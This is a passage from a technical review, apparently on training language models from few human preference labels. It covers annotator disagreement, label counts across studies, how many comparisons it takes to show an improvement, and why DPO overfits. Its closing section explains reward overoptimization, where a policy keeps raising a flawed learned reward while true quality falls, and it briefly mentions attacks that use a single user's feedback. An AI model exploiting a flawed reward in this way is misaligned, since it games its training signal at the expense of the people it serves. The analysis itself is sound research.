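$$|L_{\text{pop}} - L_{\text{train}}| \le \frac{1}{3U}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,U\left(\frac{W}{m} + B\right)}\right]$$

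- $U$ is again the number of users who gave labels, and $m$ the number of labels from each.
- $W$ is the variance of the loss within one user's labels, averaged over users.
- $B$ is the variance between users in their average loss.
- $g$ is $\ln(2/\delta)$, which grows as one demands more certainty.

As before, more labels per user reduce the influence of $W$ but not of $B$, and for a fixed total number of labels the bound is smallest with one label from each person. The losses run from 0 to 1, so the gap can't exceed 1, but for a single user at 95% certainty the right-hand side is at least 2.46. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a model trained on one person's session, however long the session is.

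Barreto and colleagues also tested reward models on 500 simulated users who had given no training labels. An ordinary reward model, which doesn't distinguish between users, predicted the new users' choices better when the population's tastes were more alike.

### How much do people disagree?

Nobody has measured $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ for chatbot users in general, but rates of agreement between raters give some idea of them. These rates vary widely with the material. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students labeled each of 50 difficult comparisons from RewardBench, a test set whose pairs are meant to have a clear winner. Their majority vote matched the official label 98% of the time, though a majority vote hides some individual disagreement. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students each judged 300 pairs of answers, and any two of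 them agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers who compared texts for psychological depth agreed about as often as they would by chance, and sometimes less.

Not all of this disagreement reflects differences in taste. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. People are also inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where their first preference had been slight.

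If each label matched a person's settled preference 80% of the time, someone who labeled the same pairs twice would give the same answer on 68% of them, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. So two raters who agree on 70% of pairs may not differ in taste. To estimate $\tau^2$, a researcher has to ask the same people the same questions twice, and preference datasets rarely include such repeats.

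*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a few accidental repeats in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries. When the same person scored nearly identical exchanges, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 about 20% of the time. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, presumably because it contained nothing to have an opinion about.

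Such noise is not always purely random. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. More labels would average out random noise, which belongs to $\sigma^2$, but not a systematic difference like this one. In a session with a single user, a habit of rating lower would look just like a preference.

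Ordinary feedback also misses large differences in what people prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. Language models' answers varied much less. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. People may therefore appear to agree in ordinary preference data because all the answers they saw were alike.

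### Testing models on people who gave no labels

A more direct approach is to train a model on some people's data and test it on others'. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using BERT, an early language model, and questions written by crowd workers. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions from workers who hadn't contributed to the training data than on a random sample. On two other datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the tests. For the science questions and one of the other datasets, adding a few of a new worker's questions to the training data raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, so the new workers' questions weren't simply harder. The model had partly learned how particular people write. But these workers wrote the questions themselves, which reveals far more about a person's habits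 than choosing between two answers does.

Reward models seem to transfer better. The table shows how often they picked the response a person preferred, where guessing would give 50%. The "same people" column uses comparisons that weren't in the training data.

| Who gave the training labels | What they judged | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, reward model (Li and colleagues) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 60.3% | 59.2% |
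| Ten workers, DPO (Li and colleagues) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| One researcher, "PhD 1" (*TIGER*) | Research ideas | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| One researcher, "PhD 2" (*TIGER*) | Research ideas | 80.0% | 74.7% |

Li and colleagues trained models on 23,292 comparisons from the ten most active workers and tested them on 11,373 from everyone else. The models predicted the other workers' choices about as well as those of the ten, but neither very well. Training on ten people together had probably already averaged out much of what was particular to each person. Results were similar with more people. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM users, and it reached 64% accuracy on 278 others.

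The last two rows come closer to the case of a single user. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two doctoral researchers each rate the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas and trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings. Each model predicted the other researcher's preferences only two to five points less accurately than the model trained on that researcher's own ratings. Most of what the models learned from one person was evidently useful for the other.

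That is encouraging, but the two raters were both researchers and may have been unusually alike. Gu and colleagues also collected ratings of the same ideas from three language models. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted PhD 2's preferences only 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. So how well one rater's judgments predict another's preferences depends on who the two are. Also, 2,000 ratings are many more than anyone would give in one session.

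Another experiment suggests that the shared part may be nearly all that a reward model can learn from existing data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a shared reward plus a personal deviation for each user, much like $r + d_u$. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from deliberately varied answers. The shared part, fitted to 140 Community Alignment users, predicted the choices of 60 new users 2.9 percentage points better than the original reward model did, about the same gain as for the training users. The personal parts added nothing, and a user's own reward predicted that user's choices no better than the reward fitted to a randomly chosen other person.

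The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. On artificial users with planted preferences, a user's own reward beat another user's by 40 points. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences might be weaker, or take a form their method can't detect. If $d_u$ really is small in these datasets, the earlier calculation was too pessimistic. With $\rho = 0.02$ instead of 0.2, one user's 100 labels would be worth about 34 independent ones. However, the reward fitted to "another user" still contained the shared part, which came from everybody's labels, so the experiment doesn't show that one person's labels would have been enough to learn the shared part.

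*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tests whether reward models can pick the response that meets a particular user's stated needs. Models with no information about the user were right 70 to 75% of the time, because people generally want qualities such as a clear structure and practical advice. A model that received the user's actual criteria was right at least 97% of the time. General preferences therefore raised accuracy only about halfway from guessing to a nearly perfect score.

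Predicting a choice is also easier than producing an output that someone will like, because training a generative model against a reward can magnify small differences. The results for language-model raters in *TIGER* are tentative evidence of this. Reward models trained on ratings from Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each predicted the other rater's choices almost as well as their own rater's, to within about one point. Yet when Gu and colleagues used the reward models to train idea generators, each language-model rater preferred the generator trained on its own ratings to the ones trained for the other two raters.

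No known study trains a generative model on one user's session and then has other people judge it on their own requests. *LLM Hypnosis* used a single user's feedback, but its experiments were deliberate attacks. Gu and colleagues trained a separate generator on the ratings of each of two doctoral researchers. The researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. Neither researcher judged the generator trained for the other.

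## How many labels are needed for a measurable improvement?

Published experiments have used from about fifty labels to tens of thousands. The low counts come from narrow changes, such as a new writing style, in models that could already produce the desired output. Improvements across many kinds of request have taken thousands of labels or more. Showing that a model has improved requires more comparisons beyond the training labels. It takes about 200 if people prefer the new model 60% of the time, and nearly 5,000 if they prefer it 52% of the time.

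### Label counts since 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For each passage, a hired labeler picked the best of four continuations. Models trained on 5,000 of these choices did about as well as models trained on 10,000 or 20,000, and performance dropped only with fewer than 5,000.

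Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 labels, people preferred the model's summaries even to human-written ones, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labelers more carefully, and the labelers spent thousands of hours on the task. The resulting model summarized Reddit posts better than a model ten times its size trained only on example summaries.

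In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied label counts without paying for human labels. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth and trained smaller reward models on them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Going through the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

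More recent methods try to learn more from each label. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) uses a language model to generate reasons for each recorded choice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) selects which answers to compare. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) replaces bare choices with written reviews.

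| Year | Source | Labels | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 choices among four | GPT-2, style of story continuations | Preferred to the original model on 88% (cheerful) and 86% (descriptive) of passages |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | 60,000 choices among four | GPT-2, summaries | Preferred to the original model on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles |
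| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | 1.3-billion-parameter model, Reddit summaries | Preferred to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for the larger model without feedback |
| 2022 | Gao and colleagues | Under about 2,000 simulated comparisons | Reward models, general instructions | Little better than guessing |
| 2025 | Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 comparisons | Llama-3-8B as a reward model | On par with reward models trained on large datasets |
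| 2026 | Asghari and colleagues | Under 20,000 simulated comparisons | Gemma 9B, general requests | As good as standard training on 200,000 |
| 2026 | Ye and Benton | Roughly 7,500 reviews by a stronger AI | Qwen3-8B, short stories | About 80% of the gain from some 150,000 direct scores |

These results can't be compared directly, because a reward model can predict choices well without making the generator better. The counts are even smaller for HERO, which used 512 labels for one picture prompt, and for a summarizer whose style changed after 50 comments, but each of these models had to satisfy only one person on one kind of request.

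Each additional label tends to help less than the one before. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of the reward models' training data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the effect over a much wider range of data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters simulated the user's choices, and smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of them. Each smaller model then selected the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The true reward of the selected answers rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000.

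The curve fitted closely from 600 comparisons upward, which makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely. Gao and colleagues' threshold may therefore apply only to their older models. They themselves doubted their finding that larger reward models need as many labels as smaller ones to start improving, because other experiments at OpenAI contradicted it.

More labels for the reward model improved results in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), especially when they covered new prompts instead of more answers to the same ones. A single session tends to supply the less useful kind, because one person usually works on a few related requests. Adding prompts for the model to practice on, without new human judgments, had limited or negative effects in two studies. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, a nine-billion-parameter model improved quickly at the start of reinforcement learning and then only marginally,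 although its scores from the reward model kept rising. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell as the share of newly collected prompts in the training data rose from 10% to 20% and 50%.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction so far in the number of labels needed for general requests. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on example answers but not on preferences. They simulated the user with a reward model that was based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a choice at random with that probability. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and science, among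 other subjects, and the choices arrived in batches of 64.

The experiment compared four ways of using these choices:

- **Offline RLHF** is the standard recipe, with every choice made on answers from the original model before training starts.
- **Periodic RLHF** works in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Each round collects choices on answers from the latest policy, then trains the reward model and the policy again from their starting points.
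- **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and the policy a little after every batch, so each new choice concerns answers that the current policy gives.
- **Information-directed exploration** does the same, but also estimates what the reward model doesn't yet know and picks the pairs to compare accordingly.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Win rates were measured against the original model on 1,000 new prompts.

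Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks to the reward model to estimate its uncertainty. Each network learns from the same choices but includes a fixed random part, so the networks' predictions agree where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere. For every prompt, the policy generates sixteen answers, and the system selects the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the networks.

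One of the prompts asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would waste a label, since the two answers mean the same thing and the networks all make nearly the same prediction. Comparing "Positive" with "Neutral" is more useful. If half the networks gave "Positive" an 80% chance of being preferred and half gave it 20%, the average would be 50%, the same as for two equally good answers, but the variance would be 0.09 instead of zero. The variance therefore separates pairs whose answers are about equally good from pairs the reward model can still learn from.

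The "affirmative nudge" deals with a different problem. The policy update uses a signal for each answer: the reward model's estimate of its chance of winning, minus one half. If the plain apology has a 60% chance against the gushing one, the signals are +0.1 and −0.1, so training pushes one answer up as hard as it pushes the other down. Online methods of this kind tend to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to every signal:

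$$\text{signal} = P(\text{this answer wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, chosen here for illustration, the signals become +0.12 and −0.08. The nudge prevented the collapse without slowing learning. A plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability shifts probability to other texts, including bad ones the policy has never produced, while the nudge slightly favors whatever the policy already writes. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights, but not to the original model.

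The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold reduction in choices is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves of the form $w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are adjustable. Extrapolating these curves gives a prediction that a million choices with the new method would give the same win rate as a billion with offline RLHF. The tenfold reduction is more reliable, because a billion choices is 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for.

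Even that result comes from a simulated user, and the same simulator also judged the final win rates. It also doesn't show that one person could improve a general model in an afternoon, because 20,000 choices make up more than 300 batches, and a session of 50 labels is less than one batch.

### Why some changes need so few labels

How much the labels must cover has a large effect. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gain in average reward:

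$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across possible answers.
- $K$ is how far the policy may move from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons.
- $p$ is the probability that any given answer is a candidate for the new prompt.

The maximum gain depends on the number of labels $M$ only through $pM$, where $p$ is the fraction of labels relevant to the next request. Fifty comparisons that are all relevant allow the same maximum gain as 5,000 comparisons of which 1% are relevant. A user who keeps asking for the same kind of apology therefore needs far fewer labels than a general assistant does. The exact limits mean little in practice because the theory treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, while a real reward model can learn from one gushing apology that people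 may dislike another.

A model's existing knowledge can reduce the number of labels it needs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated a learner that had to rank 100 items with no prior knowledge of them, and the most efficient method tested still used up to 2,500 comparisons. Ye and Benton's experiments give a more realistic measure. Training against Claude Haiku 4.5's own scores for research plans achieved 39% of the possible gain before the model received any expert feedback. Training against the weaker Qwen3-8B's own scores for short stories achieved only 8%.

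Labels also differ in how much information they can carry. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a choice among four, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, at most two. Noise sharply reduces this, so a two-way label that matches the user's settled preference 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits. Fifty such labels carry at most 14 bits, enough in the ideal case to single out one of about 15,000 equally likely possibilities. That may be plenty for choosing among styles the model can already produce, but it is very little for teaching the model something new.

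With thousands of labels, noise matters less. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% of the cheerful continuations (chance is 25%), yet 5,000 labels still produced a good model. Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed a third of the labels, and the reward still grew in much the same way, though the fit was looser. They suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

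### Can better questions save labels?

A label is most useful on a pair where either answer could still be better, even if the reward difference is more uncertain for another pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a reward model only has to identify which answer is better, not exactly how much better. Suppose the model estimates that the plain apology's reward is higher by 1.5, give or take 1. The plain apology is almost certainly better, so another label would add little. If a second pair differs by 0.2, give or take 0.5, either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun's method subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the user would see the second.

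The method was tested on a public set of human preferences about chatbot answers, with 50 pairs labeled at a time and results averaged over 50 runs. It predicted choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers, the advantage over some of the alternatives was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

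Simulations can make the reduction in labels look much larger. In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's ranking task, a method that favored pairs with uncertain outcomes did as well with under 2,500 comparisons as random pairing did with more than 17,500. But their learner had to discover each item's value separately, so badly chosen pairs slowed its learning more than they would slow a language model's.

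Ye and Benton tried two ways of selecting outputs for review: those on which the grader's scores varied most, and those on which the grader disagreed most with the expert. Neither worked better than choosing outputs at random.

A short session also makes it hard to choose pairs based on the user's earlier answers. Zhao and Jun update their reward model after every 50 labels and Asghari and colleagues after every 64, so a user who gives only 50 labels would see pairs chosen before the system had learned anything from that user. Selection could still help if the system updated after each answer or started with a good model of how people's tastes usually differ.

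### Written feedback in place of bare choices

To measure how many labels people could save by explaining their choices, Ye and Benton used a stronger AI model as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each review contained detailed reasoning and a score.

The approach that used the fewest expert reviews turned ten reviewed outputs into a rubric, a set of grading instructions for a weaker model. Training against the weaker model's scores recovered up to 35% of the possible gain for stories. Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's full reviews worked much better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans, it recovered the whole gain with ten times fewer. When the grader was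 trained only on the expert's scores, the policy began exploiting it much sooner, so the written reasons in the full reviews clearly helped.

Even after these reductions, thousands of reviews are still needed, each far longer than the comments people leave in a chat. A short comment from an ordinary user, such as "too long", will reduce the number of labels needed by less than one of these reviews does.

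GFRIEND tries to supply the missing reasons automatically. A language model judges each labeled pair several times and explains each judgment, without being shown which answer the person chose. Training then favors the judgments that match the person's choice over those that don't. If two of five judgments match, pairing each of them with the three that don't yields six training pairs from one label. But if the user clicked the wrong answer, all six pairs are wrong. Zhao and colleagues also selected their 3,000 comparisons for quality from a set of 80,000, which wouldn't be possible with one user's session.

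A method that learns from very few labels may need many more to show that it works. Checking used up much of the labelling that Ye and Benton's method saved. In their story experiment, writing a rubric took ten reviews, but choosing among candidate rubrics took 800, and each check on whether training had begun to do harm took another 100.

### How many comparisons show that a model has improved?

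Suppose judges compare the old and new models' answers on $n$ prompts. If the models are equally good, the new model's win rate will vary around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. By convention, researchers call a result significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference.

A real improvement can miss this mark through bad luck. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true win rate $p$ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the mark:

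$$p - 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.4}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{1.96}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 in the final formula is 1.4 squared, and it matches the cutoff only by coincidence.

| True win rate of the new model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 22 |
| 70% | 49 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the improvement quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Gao and colleagues gave this as one reason for using a simulated judge. One person can't collect the thousands of reactions that a company can get by testing new versions on live users, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor have done.

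An update from one user's feedback may also leave most answers unchanged. Suppose it changes the answer to one prompt in ten, and judges prefer the new answer on 70% of those prompts. On the other prompts the two answers are identical, so judges pick each one half the time. The overall win rate is then 52%, which takes 4,900 comparisons to detect. If the developer skips the identical answers, 49 comparisons are enough, but they only show that the answers that changed are better.

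### When 200 comparisons count for less

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but comparisons on the same prompt are correlated because a model that misreads the prompt once will probably misread it again. If the intraclass correlation within a prompt is 0.3, the design effect for four comparisons per prompt is 1.9, so 196 comparisons on 49 prompts provide about as much information as 103 independent ones. It is better to use 196 different prompts.

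If one user judges all 196 comparisons on varied prompts, each comparison counts fully as evidence about that user's preferences. Under the earlier assumptions about how much tastes differ, the whole set provides only as much evidence about people in general as about five independent comparisons would.

Training also adds random variation. In Ziegler and colleagues' summary experiment, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of 1,024 Reddit posts. The choice of posts can't plausibly explain so large a gap. The extra labels probably didn't make the model worse either, since two training runs can turn out quite differently even with the same data. In their style experiments, they left out error bars because they had no estimate of this variation, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty. A few hundred comparisons can show that one particular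 model is better than another, but to show that training on 50 labels generally helps, a researcher would have to repeat the training several times, with different users.

A significant win rate can also reflect a superficial change. Stiennon and colleagues' models had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the preference for these summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points, although the largest model's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time. In a one-user test, comparing answers of similar length would help to distinguish a general improvement from a change in length.

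The tests should also include requests unrelated to the feedback. Stiennon and colleagues tried their Reddit-trained model on news articles, and it summarized them almost as well as a model trained on news summaries. Training may not always carry over this well, and small losses are as hard to detect as small gains. If 200 comparisons on other tasks split evenly, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points in either direction. For mathematics or code, a developer can instead run thousands of automatically checked problems, but there is no comparable automatic check for tone or tact.

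### What can a session of 50 labels show?

The same 50 labels can't both train a model and test it. If the user spends all 50 comparing the old and new models on fresh prompts, the new one must win at least 33 comparisons for a significant result. A model with a true win rate of 70% will reach 33 wins nearly 80% of the time, but one with a true win rate of 60% will do so less than a quarter of the time. When the weaker model does pass, its observed win rate is at least 66%, so successes reported from small studies tend to overstate the improvement. A result of 33 wins out of 50 is compatible with a true win rate from about 52% to 78%.

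Splitting the session leaves 25 labels for training and 25 for testing. To show a measurable improvement, the new model has to win 18 of the 25 test comparisons, and it needs a true win rate of about 78% to have a good chance of doing so. A style change that the user asked for might well reach that win rate, as the summarizer did after 50 written comments. A modest improvement in reasoning quality would almost certainly go undetected.

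Any such result holds only for this user and the kinds of request tested. Fifty answers are also too few to rule out rare harm. If the user finds no serious errors in them, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

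## Why do models overfit when preference labels are few?

The usual losses treat a preference as certain when all the recorded choices agree, which is always the case when there is only one choice. A session also covers only a few of the outputs a model can produce, so training can shift the model towards outputs nobody has judged. Stopping early or training only a small adapter often limits overfitting without removing its cause.

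### Why one label implies an infinite preference

Suppose the user has compared the plain apology with the gushing one once and picked the plain one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for this label is $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two rewards. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap fits the label best.

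Asking the same question again helps only if the user's answers differ. If the user picks the plain apology $k$ times out of $n$, the best-fitting gap is $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, which is 0.69 for two out of three and infinite for three out of three. Suppose the user would pick the plain apology 70% of the time, a true gap of 0.85. Three labels would then all agree with probability $0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$, making the fitted gap infinite. In about 3% of cases, all three labels would favor the wrong apology. Ten labels would all agree less than 3% of the time, but few users would answer the same question ten times.

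A model may overfit to a pair with few labels even when other pairs have many. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three outputs, where A's true reward is 1 higher than B's and C's. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B, but only one of A with C. That one label has a 27% chance of favoring C. If it does, the fitted reward for C is infinitely higher than the one for A, and the trained policy produces only C.

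Real reward models are less extreme, because outputs share the same weights and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, but they still overfit. With reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that the loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the training data.

### Why a stronger KL penalty doesn't rescue DPO

The KL weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favors the better answer only when the reward gap between the two answers is finite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every label favors one answer, DPO's optimum gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. This happens because unanimous labels make the fitted reward gap infinite, and dividing it by $\beta$ leaves it infinite.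 A few labels are more likely than many to agree by chance, so the KL penalty is most likely to fail when labels are few.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the weight $\beta$ "cannot alter the final destination" of training, though it changes how quickly training gets there. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible outputs and one label for each pair, with the labels forming a consistent ranking. DPO ended up always choosing the top-ranked output at every $\beta$ they tried.

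RLHF with a separate reward model may be more robust in practice because the reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### IPO: a finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

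$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the bracketed term in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser. The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, while the IPO loss rises as $h$ moves away from the target in either direction.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, so the odds of the plain apology against the gushing one should rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. If these were the only two answers and the reference model wrote each half the time, the policy would write the plain one 99.3% of the time. The table compares the two methods' optimal policies in this example.

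| Labels favoring the plain apology | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\beta = 1$ | IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1, or 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 99.9% | 54% | 84% |

IPO makes the KL weight effective again, but the developer has to choose it well. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, a single click still nearly eliminates the gushing apology. IPO also sets the same target for one label as for a hundred unanimous ones, so it limits the update without accounting for the amount of evidence. Pessimistic updates try to adjust for that amount.

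The target is also the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this trains the model too strongly on pairs of nearly equal quality and too weakly on pairs with a clear winner. A user who slightly prefers one greeting to another would change the model as much as one who rejects a reply that invents a discount. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four outputs, not on language models.

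### What early stopping and small adapters hide

Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and after a few passes the gap $g$ is still modest. Each step widens the gap less as it grows, because the gradient from a label is proportional to $1-\sigma(g)$, which falls from 0.5 at $g = 0$ to 0.007 at $g = 5$.

Zhu and colleagues explain why a single pass often works well. If all rewards start equal, one training step changes each output's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their example, A would have about 460 more wins than losses, so its reward would be far higher than C's even if C won its only comparison.

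When a user gives 50 labels on 50 different pairs, no output is tested heavily. Training pushes the model toward every winner equally, including those the user clicked by mistake. The size of the push depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on how certain the preference is. The developer needs extra labels for testing to find a good stopping point, but a short session has few to spare.

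Different pairs may also need different stopping points. In a simplified model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues show that DPO lowers the preferred answer's probability fastest when the two answers are similar. Stopping early enough for those pairs can leave others undertrained. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO can start to overoptimize even before finishing its first pass through the data.

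Small adapters can overfit too. With 50 labels, even a rank-4 adapter for a single GPT-3 matrix has nearly 2,000 trainable parameters per label. If some setting of these parameters ranks all 50 pairs correctly, strengthening its effect will usually lower the loss further. A low rank limits the kinds of change training can make, but not their size.

### Outputs that nobody rated

Even a finite target leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the model could also write a third apology, one the user never saw, with a long account of the courier's problems. The reference model writes each of the three a third of the time. IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ only requires the plain apology to be 148 times as likely as the gushing one. A policy that writes the plain apology 66.2% of the time, the gushing one 0.4% and the unseen one 33.3% meets this requirement. A policy that writes the unseen apology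 99% of the time and the plain one less than 1% can meet it too. Both have the same loss, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show for this kind of example. In a real model, the result depends on how changing the probability of one text affects the probabilities of others, which the user's label doesn't control.

DPO can even make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose the model writes the plain and the gushing apology 10% of the time each, and training reduces these shares to 1% and 0.0001%. The plain apology is now 10,000 times as likely as the gushing one, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. Yet 19 percentage points of probability have moved to texts that weren't in the comparison. Fisch and colleagues prove that when no answer appears in more than one pair, some of DPO's optimal policies put almost all probability on responses outside the training data. Other researchers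 have seen preferred answers become less likely in actual DPO training.

A separate reward model scores outputs that people never compared, but it has to extrapolate from the few they did. If it overrates a rare output, training will make that output more common, and the error will then affect ordinary use.

### Overoptimization

The result is overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two are common, each with a probability of 49%, and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4. A flawed reward model scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it would look reliable in a test on typical outputs. The next table uses these numbers in the formula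 for the best policy under a KL penalty.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of the bad output | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one. Once the mediocre output is gone, the model can raise the learned reward further only by producing more of the bad output. A developer who watches only the learned reward sees steady progress throughout.

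Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in their simulations with language models. When they picked the best of $n$ answers according to a learned reward model, the true reward followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

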